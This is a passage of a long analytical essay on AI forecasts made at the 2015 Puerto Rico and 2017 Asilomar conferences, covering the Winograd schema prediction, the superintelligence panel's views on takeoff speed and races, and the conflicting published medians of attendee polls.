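Nobody spoke at first. Eventually two panelists answered, more tentatively than they had talked about the coming decades. The two feats they named were a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any and a high score on Winograd schemas. A recent result on the schemas had been between 50 and 60%, and the panelist who named them felt quite confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% in two years. Yudkowsky added that everyone knew that Hassabis, who was present, would have DeepMind do it if they named something too easy.

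The panel Yudkowsky described was almost certainly the one at Asilomar. He mentioned a Winograd paper, with a score of up to 70%, that could have been submitted at most 44 days after the conference. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2017) extended its submission deadline to 20 February, exactly 44 days after 7 January, and a paper accepted there reports that score. Hassabis was also on that afternoon's panel on superintelligence, but so were Musk, Kurzweil and Bostrom, who would hardly have agreed that human-level AI was very far away.

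If the exchange took place that morning, the Winograd answer came soon after LeCun had used the trophy and the suitcase to show what machines lacked. The exchange would also suggest a different social pressure at Asilomar from the one Siskind had described, which made it awkward to doubt the value of safety research. Yudkowsky thought the panelists were trying to damp down hype and expected applause for it. Both pressures could have existed, since a researcher could support safety work and still gain respect by sounding cautious about when human-level AI would arrive.

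### How the Winograd forecast turned out

The forecast ran until January 2019. A Winograd schema has two answers to choose from, so guessing scores 50%. The best entry in the first public contest, in July 2016, had scored 58% on a related set of pronoun puzzles.

*Cause-Effect Knowledge Acquisition and Neural Association Model* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) reported the 70% score, but on a selected set of problems that suited its method. The team extracted hundreds of thousands of cause-effect pairs from a large body of text and trained a neural network to judge how strongly two events were associated. The system could then choose the reading of a puzzle that linked events in the more likely way. Yudkowsky said a big breakthrough came a few months after the panel, though he didn't think this paper was the one he remembered. If there was a breakthrough, it hardly shows in the scores on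 the standard collection of 273 problems. In June 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google reported 63.7% on that collection, using language models to judge which reading made the more probable sentence.

The forecast held for its two years by a wide margin, but it would have failed had it covered a third. In February 2019, a month after the deadline, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the 273 problems. In July, Facebook's RoBERTa scored 89% on a reworked version of the puzzles. By November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute, which Etzioni ran, had reached 90.1% on the original collection by giving RoBERTa extra training on a large new set of similar problems.

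The dishwasher answer seems to have held as well, since no robot was reliably unloading dishwashers in ordinary kitchens by January 2019.

A high score was weaker evidence of common sense than LeCun's use of the trophy puzzle had suggested. Sakaguchi's group suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the wording, so they filtered such patterns out of their new set. The best model scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people. *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) asked models to pick the right reason for an answer from similar but wrong ones. Models that did well on the original puzzles struggled with this. Extra training helped, but the results could depend heavily on how the examples were distributed.

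Even so, according to the notes in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Etzioni wrote an article in early 2020 that listed limited versions of the Turing test, like Winograd schemas, among the warning signs that human-level AI was coming soon. By then his own institute had already scored above 90% on the schemas.

### Whether the long timelines rested on a model

Yudkowsky argued that someone who can say what another ten years of research will not achieve should find it much easier to say what two years will not achieve, and should have examples ready. Since the panelists had none ready, he concluded that confident talk of distant dates was not based on any model of progress. He thought the same of most talk that human-level AI was near.

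He suspected that researchers were instead reporting how hard the job felt with their current tools. But tools improve quickly. He estimated that one machine learning graduate student could do in a week what had been at the limit of the whole field about five years earlier. He also gave examples of experts who had misjudged their own work. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years off, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later.

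The examples show that a technology can seem far away until shortly before it arrives. They don't show how often that impression is wrong, because Yudkowsky picked them from technologies that did arrive. For example, people who said in 1960 that nuclear fusion power was decades away were right.

The step from two years to ten also has a gap. Yudkowsky asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which requires finding the edge of what is possible. Forecasting that human-level AI is far away only requires judging that it is well beyond that edge. A running coach can be certain that nobody will run a ninety-minute marathon in the next ten years without knowing the smallest improvement that nobody will manage in the next two.

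Bengio's list shows how this could work for AI. Suppose that each of his seven missing pieces independently has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The chance of getting all seven is then 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. A researcher with these beliefs couldn't rule out any single advance but could be very confident that human-level AI was more than ten years away. If one discovery would supply all seven, however, the chance is 50%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the missing pieces are separate problems, and the Winograd result is some evidence that they are not. The models that scored above 80% were general language models, trained mostly by predicting text, and they improved at many other tasks at the same time.

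The panelists' silence may also reflect good judgment, since people who know a fast-moving field well should hesitate to call anything impossible, particularly in public and on short notice. Yudkowsky gave them credit for this. But their caution doesn't justify the confident statements they had made a few minutes earlier, because a researcher who is that unsure about two years should be at least as unsure about twenty. Someone this cautious can still hold a long timeline, but it should have a wide range and include a real chance that human-level AI will arrive early.

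Repeatedly predicting the same long wait doesn't discredit forecasters either. A reader of the essay gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start, and it is still twenty just before the one comes up. If human-level AI depends on rare insights that arrive at random, a well-informed forecaster would keep saying "decades" until very late without being mistaken, but would have no grounds for saying it won't happen next year.

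A single exchange is weak evidence for these conclusions. The eight panelists had only a few moments to think, and the written account was published nine months later by a participant with a strong view. The slides also count against the claim that the panelists had no model at all. LeCun and Bengio had thought carefully about what current systems could not do and why, and Etzioni had a theory about what was holding progress back. But none of them had written down how long any missing piece would take, and without that, a list of obstacles fits a wait of ten years about as well as a wait of a hundred. Kurzweil did have a method that produced a date, but only because he assumed that human-level intelligence would follow once computers were powerful enough.

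## The 2017 Asilomar panel on superintelligence

On the afternoon of the same Saturday, 7 January 2017, Max Tegmark moderated a panel on what would follow human-level AI. The nine panelists were Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Ray Kurzweil, Demis Hassabis, Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, and David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University. Only Hassabis had also been on the morning panel about whether and when human-level AI would arrive.

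The organisers called the session "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", nearly the same title as in Puerto Rico. According to Conn, the programme gave the panel's question as "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" The question assumed success, so the panelists could discuss it for most of an hour without committing to a date.

### Yes, no or it's complicated

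Tegmark began with quick questions that the panelists could answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". Pepping (2017), in *AI Superintelligence*, places these questions in the first three minutes of the recording and lists the later topics as timescale, how to slow superintelligence down, risks and upsides.

The fullest written account of the round is the Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. The first question was whether the laws of physics allow superintelligence, and the second was "Will it actually happen?" The programme also listed a discussion of what the panelists would like to happen. No written account records yes-or-no answers on that, so the last column of the table lists hopes and conditions from later in the session.

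| Panelist | Is it possible? | Will it happen? | What they hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | "No", as a joke | A joke, by one account | Direct links between brains and machines, and AI for everyone |
| Bostrom | Yes | "Probably" | A slow passage to superintelligence |
| Harris | Yes | Yes, barring a catastrophe | Enough time to build it safely |
| Hassabis | Yes | Yes | Shared safety checks and no race |
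| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | A political system with good values |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | A future that still contains consciousness |
| Russell, Selman, Tallinn | Yes | Yes | Not reported |

The accounts disagree about when Musk made his joke. In the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Metz (2018) places it at the first question. As the panelists passed the microphone down the line, each of the others said yes, and Musk said "No", to knowing laughter. The Marketing AI Institute places the joke at the second question, so he may have made it twice. He made his real opinion clear later, when he told the audience, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending."

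That remark is very close to Harris's caveat that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent superintelligence. Richard Sutton had made a similar exception at Puerto Rico and put the chance of human-level AI at 90%. So Bostrom may have said "probably" because he included the chance that civilisation collapses first, which someone answering "yes" could leave out. He may have had no more doubt about the technology than the other panelists.

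The claim that superintelligence is possible is also a modest one. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. Unless evolution happened to reach the physical maximum under those constraints, something smarter can exist. The Marketing AI Institute listed among the panel's assumptions that processing power can grow without any physical limit, but it's enough for the limit to be well above the brain. Someone can accept all this and still not know whether people will find the design in twenty years or in a thousand.

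### Two waits, and which one the panel discussed

The Marketing AI Institute reported that several panelists thought the takeoff would last years, while others thought it would take days. These estimates were for the length of the takeoff, not the wait for human-level AI.

As far as the written accounts show, few panelists gave a date for human-level AI on stage, so most dates in this table come from other occasions.

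| Panelist | Human-level AI | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | No date reported | Perhaps days |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Up to 16 years, from his two published dates |
| Hassabis | About 2030, as he later recalled | Depends on the architecture |
| Bostrom | No date of his own | Probably explosive (2014) |
| Chalmers | More likely than not by 2100 (2010) | Within decades (2010) |
| Selman | No date | Uneven, with no single moment of arrival |
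| Russell | Superhuman AI probably in his children's lifetime (2015) | No length reported |
| Harris | Thought the date should comfort nobody | No length reported |
| Tallinn | No date reported | No length reported, but he feared sudden jumps |

Musk said that once an AI was as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it "could be only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity put together. He was counting from a late starting point, since a machine might be able to do everything most people can do for some years before it matches the most inventive person alive. If that took five years, his estimate would be five years and a few days when counted from the ordinary human level. The accounts of the panel don't give his reasoning. The usual argument for such speed is that a machine able to do AI research can also be copied onto every available computer, and the copies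 work around the clock.

Kurzweil expected a long dispute about whether human-level AI had arrived. He said people dismiss each advance as not really AI, as they had with chess, Go and self-driving cars. According to Big Think's transcript, he said that by the time the controversy settles, "we will realize that it's been around for a few years." This is hard to reconcile with Musk's answer, because people could not spend years disputing whether machines had reached human level if those machines had surpassed humanity within a week.

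Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives 2045 as the date of the singularity, 16 years after his date for human-level AI. He expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of 2005. Superintelligence requires far less than that, so his dates imply a takeoff of at most 16 years, and possibly much less.

Selman doubted that there would be a clear starting point. He thought machines would pass people "in a number of areas, but not in all at the same time". Russell had said something similar at Puerto Rico when he predicted narrow corridors of ability. If they are right, the length of the takeoff depends heavily on how human-level AI is defined. Suppose machines overtake people at mathematics in 2030, at writing in 2040 and at the last remaining cognitive task in 2050. Human-level AI arrives only in 2050 by Tegmark's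 definition, twenty years after machines surpassed people at mathematics. The takeoff measured from that date could be very short, though people would already have seen two decades of gradual change. Some of the panel's disagreement may have been about when to start measuring and not about how fast AI would improve.

Hassabis said the timing depended on which architecture delivered human-level AI, according to Nature World News (2017). If a system has to learn from the physical world, the supply of data will limit its progress, as Dileep George had argued at Puerto Rico. A system limited mainly by computing power could speed up as soon as its owners bought more chips. Since nobody in 2017 knew which kind would come first, Hassabis's refusal to give a number seems the most defensible answer on the panel.

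If Hassabis's later recollection is right, he went on stage at Asilomar expecting human-level AI around 2030. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports him saying that DeepMind's expectation hasn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted AGI in twenty years.

Chalmers and Bostrom had already written about how long human-level AI would take to arrive and how soon superintelligence would follow. In a 2010 paper, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance by 2100. He argued that machines smarter than people would follow within decades, a deliberately cautious figure, since advocates of the idea usually said years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made no such allowance for caution and judged that the takeoff, if it came, would probably be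 explosive.

### Why the takeoff mattered more

Harris argued that a distant arrival date was no reason to relax. He said people who find 50 or 100 years consoling are assuming they know "how long it will take to build this safely", and that it will take less time than that. He was comparing two unknown numbers, the time until human-level AI arrives and the time needed to make it safe. If AI takes fifty years and safety takes sixty, the safety work will finish ten years too late. But Harris was wrong to call the importance of the time horizon an illusion, because for any given estimate of how long safety research needs, a later arrival makes it more likely that the research will be finished in time.

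The length of the takeoff also determines how much people can still correct after human-level AI exists. In a thirty-year takeoff, a government could observe the machines, pass a bad law and replace it, and researchers could find flaws in one generation of systems before building the next. A three-day takeoff would leave no time for this, so every precaution would have to be in place beforehand. Nature World News reported Hassabis's concern that things might happen faster than society can respond.

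A short takeoff also makes a small lead matter much more. If going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes a week, a company six months ahead of its rivals will have superintelligence before any of them reach human level. If it takes ten years, a six-month lead may hardly matter. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore have a strong reason to worry about races, even if they think human-level AI is a century off.

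### Proposals for slowing it down

Bostrom had little hope of slowing AI research in general, because there were "big forces pushing on it". He thought it would be easier to influence the final stage, by ensuring that whoever reaches superintelligence first has enough of a lead to "slow down for a few months" during the transition. He had proposed this in a talk just before the panel. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the talk covered how the problems of controlling and governing AI interact, and openness in AI development.

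These quotations come from a post by the campaigner Rufo Guerreschi, *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*. According to Guerreschi, Bostrom also thought that a slow passage would be "great", but that the advantages of being first make it hard to see how it could happen unless there were only one possible leader, who could stop and think.

Hassabis wanted the most capable developers to agree on safety procedures. He suggested they might decide that a system needed three years of checking. He said coordination was the problem to work on first, because companies in a race cut corners on safety work that doesn't make their AI more capable. He expected coordination between national governments to be even harder.

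The two proposals need different conditions. A developer that pauses alone can do so only while its lead lasts, so a six-month lead allows a pause of at most six months. The three-year check that Hassabis imagined would need either a very long lead or an agreement that rivals keep. Bostrom's plan doesn't require competitors to trust each other, but one developer has to be clearly ahead and want to pause.

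Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had studied this problem using a mathematical model of an AI race. Each team decides how much care to take, and more care slows it down. The team with the best combination of skill and haste wins, and a disaster is more likely if the winner took less care. One result was that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, because a team that can see it is slightly behind knows it could win by being slightly less careful. The model leaves out agreements and regulators, so it describes the situation Hassabis wanted to avoid but doesn't show how well his remedy would work. According to Slate Star Codex, political scientists and lawyers at the conference had the same worry and concluded that countries would need domestic regulation and international cooperation.

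Musk wanted almost the opposite of Bostrom's plan for a single leader. He thought a good future required wide access to AI and a fast, direct connection between brains and computers. Big Think quotes him as saying that if only a small group had such powers, its members could become "dictators". Bostrom's plan carries this danger, because a developer with a comfortable lead in superintelligence would have power over everyone else. But Musk's plan makes a pause much harder, because no one can stop to check a system when many others have one nearly as good. From the audience, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson asked whether AI tended towards winner-take-all outcomes anyway. If it does, the even distribution Musk wanted will not last unless someone enforces it.

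Musk proposed the connection to the brain as a way for people to live alongside superintelligence, and a few months later he unveiled a company, Neuralink, to develop it. He argued that people are already cyborgs with a slow link to their phones. But a faster link wouldn't speed up the person's own thinking, and it is unclear why the human would keep making the decisions once the machine was far cleverer. Musk also proposed regulation. He dislikes regulators, but pointed out that aircraft, cars, drugs and food all have them, and said AI had to count as a public risk too. Six months later he called for government oversight again, speaking to the governors of the American states (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*).

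Kurzweil and Chalmers raised problems that a slower transition to superintelligence would not solve. Kurzweil said that even a perfectly safe AI would not help if the political system using it had become totalitarian. Chalmers warned of a world run by AI in which nothing is conscious, according to Big Think's *Jaan Tallinn*.

### What nine yeses are worth

The panel's unanimity impressed many people who later wrote about it, but someone could answer "yes" to both of Tegmark's questions and still think superintelligence was probably centuries away. One of the AI researchers whom Oren Etzioni surveyed in 2016 held that view. Asked when superintelligence would arrive, the researcher wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

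The survey, summarised by BioEdge, was part of the article that Russell and Allan Dafoe had answered. About 25% of the respondents, all members of AI's main professional association, thought superintelligence would never happen. About 92%, including those 25%, thought it was beyond the foreseeable horizon, which Etzioni defined as more than 25 years away. If the organisers had drawn nine people at random from a group in which a quarter say "never", the chance of drawing nobody from that quarter would have been low but not negligible, at 0.75^9, or about 7.5%.

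The panel was not a random sample of AI researchers. Russell and Selman sat on the conference's organising committee, and Tallinn and Musk had helped to pay for the event. The best-known doubters, Etzioni and Yann LeCun, had sat on the morning panel. The nine panelists also answered in public and in turn, so most had heard several others say "yes" before they spoke. Their answers are therefore useless as an estimate of what AI researchers thought. However, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio would probably also have called superintelligence possible. They differed from the afternoon's panelists mainly over how near it was and how much to worry, which the opening questions did not cover.

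Etzioni objected more sharply in March 2018, at a conference in Palm Springs where Harris had just debated the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Metz reports that Etzioni said the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for worrying now was "very much a fringe argument". His description of Musk's side is roughly half right about the Asilomar panel. Bostrom and Chalmers are philosophers, Harris is a writer, and Musk and Tallinn made their names as entrepreneurs. But Russell and Selman are prominent AI researchers, Hassabis ran one of the world's best laboratories, and Kurzweil had built AI products for decades.

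Such people's agreement deserves some weight because they knew about work that outsiders hadn't seen. According to Metz, two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in January 2016, LeCun said that a machine that strong at Go was unlikely to exist. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, which Hassabis knew but LeCun, who ran a rival laboratory, did not. Musk also claimed inside knowledge when he told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI.

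However, such inside knowledge is most useful for near-term dates, and the nine panelists were answering questions about physics and the eventual future. Hassabis's private results could be little help in judging whether superintelligence was possible in principle. The agreement was better evidence of intentions. Metz writes that OpenAI, which Musk helped found, had the explicit goal of creating superintelligence with safeguards. He also writes that the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI saw the learning methods behind AlphaGo as a path to it. When the leaders of well-funded laboratories believe that something can be built and are trying to build it, it becomes more likely to arrive early. These leaders also had an interest in saying that superintelligence could be built, since belief in the goal helps a laboratory recruit staff and raise money.

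### How the panel was retold

Media accounts dropped some of the panel's caution. Musk had said that the takeoff "could be" a matter of days. Big Think wrote that the AI "will" surpass the smartest human in days, and Nature World News wrote that it would be "only a matter of days". Big Think also wrote that superintelligence was just a matter of when, and that "The predictions ranged from days to years." A reader would naturally take this to mean days or years from 2017, but the predictions were about how long the takeoff would last.

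Nature World News made the same confusion worse. Its article presents the panelists as answering how long machines would take to develop superintelligence, and reports that Bostrom said it might happen in the next few decades. It then gives Musk's answer of days and other panelists' "several years", but those are estimates of the takeoff, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The article adds that nobody said it would take more than 100 years. If that remark was also about the takeoff, as most of the discussion was, it is no evidence that anyone expected superintelligence by 2117.

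By November, The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) had changed the second question to whether superintelligence was "likely" and reported that all nine panelists answered "yes", omitting Bostrom's "probably" and Harris's condition.

Guerreschi went furthest, writing that all the panelists "agreed that Superintelligence may be just years or a decade away". He gave this as the reason they supposedly agreed that the world urgently needed international governance of AI. None of the quotations in his post contains a date. Kurzweil, the panelist with the earliest well-known forecast, did not expect even human-level AI until 2029, twelve years after the panel. Guerreschi probably took the "years" from the takeoff discussion and counted them from 2017. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 and a five-year takeoff would have said "years" on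 stage but expected superintelligence in 2065.

The word "may" makes Guerreschi's claim easier to defend, since a person can think superintelligence is probably fifty years away without ruling out ten. But that allows only a small chance of ten years, and no account shows all nine panelists allowing even that. Nor did the hosts hear agreement on a decade. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) said that a major change was coming "over unknown timescales". Guerreschi's claim about governance is only somewhat better supported. Hassabis called for coordination and saw it as a global problem, but Musk's examples were ordinary industry regulators, and Bostrom mostly wanted the leader to have a bigger lead.

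Metz's account in the New York Times, published seventeen months after the event, is much more accurate on this point. He reports the question about whether superintelligence was possible, makes clear that Musk was joking when he answered "No", and attributes no date to the panel. The closest he comes to a date is a later remark by Hassabis, who wanted to use the present calm to prepare for when things get serious "in the decades to come".

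## The attendee polls and the conflicting dates reported for them

At the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, the organisers asked the AI researchers by what year they thought human-level AI was 50% likely. The Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the median answer as 2045. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes the same poll in an almost identical sentence, but gives the median as 2055. Both add that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

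### What FLI published about the 2015 poll

FLI doesn't seem to have published the question, how many people answered it or how the answers were collected. FLI's myths page gives the poll as an example of surveys that ask "how many years from now" human-level AI will be at least 50% likely, which is the closest available text to the question's wording. At most about thirty AI researchers were there to answer.

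The timing of the poll is also unknown. Richard Sutton told the guests on the first morning that he gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040, and Nick Bostrom showed them survey results with the same date on the second afternoon. Guests who answered after seeing 2040 in both talks may have shifted their own estimates towards it.

The Future of Life Institute also described the result in two vaguer ways. One is in its *AI FAQ* (2015), the earliest dated account, published nine months after the conference. The other is in its *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for the general public.

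| Text | What it reports about the AI researchers in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|
| FLI's FAQ, October 2015 | Most put the odds above 50% for this century, and many gave a much shorter timeline |
| FLI's introduction | Most guessed before 2060 |
| FLI's myths page | Median of 2045 |
| Tegmark, chapter 1 | Median of 2055 |
| Tegmark, chapter 4 | About half guessed by 2055 |

The two vaguer statements are compatible with a median of either 2045 or 2055, since in both cases most researchers could have answered before 2060. "Before 2060" fits 2055 slightly better, because someone summarising a median of 2045 would more naturally have written "before 2050", but the writer may have had a larger majority in mind.

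The page with FLI's introduction contains both "before 2060" and the 2045 median, because FLI reprints the myths text further down. The news agency Pressenza republished the introduction without the myths, so FLI may have written the 2060 sentence first and added the 2045 median later, without noticing that readers might compare them.

### Possible reasons for the ten-year gap

The simplest explanation is that one of the dates is a slip, since 2045 and 2055 differ by one digit, but it is hard to say which is wrong. Tegmark gives 2055 in two chapters, in different words, and writes that the date had "dropped to 2047" two years later. That only makes sense if he believed the earlier figure was 2055, so he probably didn't just mistype it, though he may have been working from a mistaken note.

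However, 2045 stayed on FLI's myths page after the book came out. The page's reading list includes *Life 3.0* and an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, so someone edited the page in October 2017 or later. They may have updated the list without looking at the poll. Neither the page nor the book mentions the other's figure.

Other surveys don't settle which date is right either. The *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) page from AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, lists seven surveys with median 50% dates between 2035 and 2050. By comparison, 2045 is ordinary and 2055 is rather late, but the conference guests may have been unusual.

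It is also possible that both figures are honest summaries of what the organisers heard:

- They may have counted different people. Tegmark writes "AI researchers" in one chapter and "AI experts" in the other, and the guests included philosophers and company heads who could count as experts but hardly as researchers.
- Some people may have answered "never". A pollster who leaves those answers out gets an earlier median than one who puts them at the end of the line.
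- If the number of answers was even, there was no single middle answer, and 2045 and 2055 could have been the two in the middle.
- In a show of hands for one year after another, the organisers would have learned only that the halfway point lay between two of the years they called out.
- There may have been two polls, or two questions. Both texts introduce the subject by asking when machines will greatly exceed human level, and then report a poll about reaching it.

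Nothing published favours any of these over a plain slip.

The two figures are closer than they look if people answered in years from now. Counted from 2015, they are waits of thirty and forty years. People usually guess long waits in round numbers, and if everyone answered twenty, thirty, forty or fifty years, one extra person could have moved the median from thirty to forty.

### An invented poll of eleven people

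Suppose that eleven researchers at a conference give these answers: 2030, 2035, 2040, 2042, 2045, 2045, 2055, 2060, 2080, 2200 and never. The median is the sixth answer, 2045. If the two people with the earliest dates had not attended, the median would be the fifth of the remaining nine answers, 2055.

Nobody has changed their mind. The median also moves to 2055 if everyone attends and two more sceptics join them, because it is then the seventh of thirteen answers. But if the two people with the *latest* answers stay at home, the median remains 2045. How far it moves depends on the spacing of the answers near the middle, which readers can't see if the pollster publishes only the median.

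The pollster's choices also affect the result. If "never" is left out of the nine answers because it isn't a date, eight remain, with 2045 and 2055 in the middle. Most people would report the midpoint, 2050, as the median, although any year between the two splits the answers in half. The arithmetic mean can't include "never" at all, and for the ten dates in the original list it is 2063, mainly because one person said 2200.

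Even if the eleven had been chosen at random from the whole field, we could conclude little more from their answers than that the field's median was probably between 2040 and 2080. Each of them would have been equally likely to answer earlier or later than the true median. The range from the third-earliest answer to the third-latest, here 2040 to 2080, would miss that median only if two or fewer of the eleven answers fell on one side of it. The chance of that is 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2^11, or about 6.5%.

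With thirty random answers, a similar calculation gives a range from the tenth-earliest to the tenth-latest, with about a 4% chance that the median of the whole group falls outside it. That range could be wide in the Puerto Rico poll, but FLI hasn't published the answers needed to calculate it. One of the four surveys that Bostrom showed in Puerto Rico, of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, had 29 replies and a median 50% date of 2050. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving reports that the mean was 2072 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 110 years.

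The guests in Puerto Rico were invited, not drawn at random, which can easily affect the result as much as the number of answers. In the other three surveys, different groups answered the same question. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* page gives a median of 2040 for people from conferences on general AI, 2048 for a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for members of the Greek AI association. Those medians are as far apart as the two figures reported for Puerto Rico.

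Earlier conference polls differed even more. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* page, 41% of respondents to an informal poll at a 2006 conference thought computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% said it would never happen, so the median was later than 2056. Three years later, attendees at a conference on general AI gave a median estimate of 2040 for when a machine would have an even chance of passing the Turing test. Passing that test is easier than simulating all of human intelligence, but the audiences also differed. The first poll probably included many college students, while the second polled people who had chosen to work on general AI or at least to hear about it.

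The 2009 poll is much better evidence than FLI's in one respect. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* page gives the number of attendees surveyed, 21, and the dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probability, so readers can see that the poll was small and judge it accordingly. FLI could have made this possible with a few extra lines.

### The 2017 figure

The only published result from Asilomar is half a sentence in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*. Tegmark recalls that about half of the AI experts in Puerto Rico had guessed 2055, and writes that "this had dropped to 2047" at the follow-up conference two years later. He doesn't name Asilomar, but it was FLI's follow-up conference that year. He doesn't give the question or the number of answers, or say whether he again counted only AI experts. Scott Siskind's Slate Star Codex post about the conference mentions no poll about dates, but this means little because he was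 recording general impressions.

Whether the 2017 estimate of 2047 shortened the expected wait for human-level AI depends on which figure for 2015 is right. If the 2015 estimate was 2055, the date moved eight years earlier and the wait fell from forty years to thirty, which suggests that two years of progress had impressed people. If it was 2045, the date moved two years later and the wait stayed at thirty years, which suggests that the researchers had learned nothing to alter their estimate. A constant wait needn't be a mistake, as the example of the twenty-sided die showed.

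If 2055 is right, the median dropped by eight years. AlphaGo's run of victories may well have changed some minds, but a median can move this far without anyone changing their mind. In the invented poll, the median fell from 2055 to 2045 when two optimists joined the original nine people.

The real polls surveyed different groups. Asilomar had more than twice as many AI researchers as Puerto Rico, so over half of those at Asilomar couldn't have answered in 2015. The newcomers included Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who would have pushed the median later if they took part, and people from OpenAI, who probably pushed it earlier. To find out whether opinion had shifted, the organisers would have had to compare the answers of people who took part both times. At least 45 guests came to both conferences, so the organisers may have been able to do that, but Tegmark doesn't report such a comparison.

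*Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists several polls from another FLI conference in Puerto Rico, held in January 2019. The organisers surveyed participants about long-term goals and held panels on the questions that divided them most: whether people should build superintelligence, who or what should be in control, and whether people would prefer general AI to be conscious. Tegmark had asked readers of *Life 3.0* much the same questions. On the last morning, everyone voted electronically on which practical steps to prioritise. The programme lists no poll about dates, though the organisers could have taken an unlisted one.

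### FLI's case for starting safety research

On its myths page, FLI rejects both the belief that superhuman AI will definitely come this century and the belief that it definitely won't. It argues that surveys such as the 2015 Puerto Rico poll show that leading experts disagree, "so we simply don't know". FLI concludes that nobody can rule out superhuman AI this century, and that researchers should start on the safety problems now because many of them may take decades to solve.

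An outsider can reasonably conclude from the experts' disagreement that the answer is unknown, though this doesn't strictly follow. If one expert says 2040 and another says 2300, at least one of them is badly wrong, but the other might have excellent reasons. An outsider who can't tell which expert to trust should be unsure. Siskind drew a similar lesson on Slate Star Codex from a larger survey, in which several experts were practically certain of strong AI by 2035 and others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. He thought the averages were deceptive and that the real finding was how unsure the researchers were.

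A poll of 50% dates is weaker evidence of disagreement than the probabilities Siskind's experts gave. Two people might each think the chance of human-level AI rises by one percentage point a year around the middle of the century, but one puts it at 50% by 2050 and the other at 40%. Their views are nearly the same, yet their 50% dates are 2050 and 2060. Some of the spread in the Puerto Rico answers may have come from small differences like this.

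Even people who answered "hundreds of years" may partly agree with those who gave earlier dates. If someone in 2015 had a 50% date of 2300 and thought a breakthrough was equally likely in each year until it happened, the chance of it not coming by 2100 would be 0.5^(85/285), or about 81%. That leaves a 19% chance of human-level AI this century, which is enough to worry about. Another person with the same 50% date might rule out this century entirely. For a decision about safety research, it would have been more useful to ask each researcher for the year by which they saw a 10% chance.

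This is also why disagreement among the experts matters less to FLI's argument than it appears to. The case for starting at once would have been stronger if every researcher in Puerto Rico had said 2045, even though they all agreed, and much weaker if they had all been sure that nothing would happen before 2300. The case for an early start rests on the fact that a good number of informed people gave early dates. FLI's introduction argues more directly, concluding from the guess of "before 2060" that it is prudent to begin. The selection of guests weakens this argument only to a limited extent, because FLI, like Stuart Russell in his talk, needs only a serious chance of early arrival.

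FLI's myths page overstates the case for safety research when it calls the research smart as long as people aren't 100% sure that superhuman AI won't come this century. By that standard, a one-in-a-trillion chance would be enough. FLI makes the case better further down the page, where it requires the risk to be "non-negligible" and compares a modest research budget with home insurance.

Starting research early is worth the money if p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that dangerous AI arrives, r is the fraction of that danger an early start would remove, L is the loss in a disaster and C is the cost of the research. The poll is evidence only about p. If L is as large as FLI had in mind, p and r can be small. For example, if FLI's $7.1 million in grants had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster, they would break even on a disaster costing $7.1 trillion, roughly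 a tenth of what the world produced that year.

The weak point is r, because early research may turn out to be about the wrong machines, whereas an insurance policy pays out by contract. FLI's fair answer, in its FAQ, is that a first round of work would at least show how much early progress is possible. An example from Asilomar supports this. According to Slate Star Codex, the technical people there discussed machines that treat their reward as an uncertain clue to what humans want. Such a machine might let people switch it off, assuming they understood human values better than it did. They thought this was feasible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up. If that was right, waiting until human-level AI was close would have been a serious mistake, whether the median estimate was 2045 or 2055.

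## How the 2015 open letter and the 2017 Asilomar principles avoided dates

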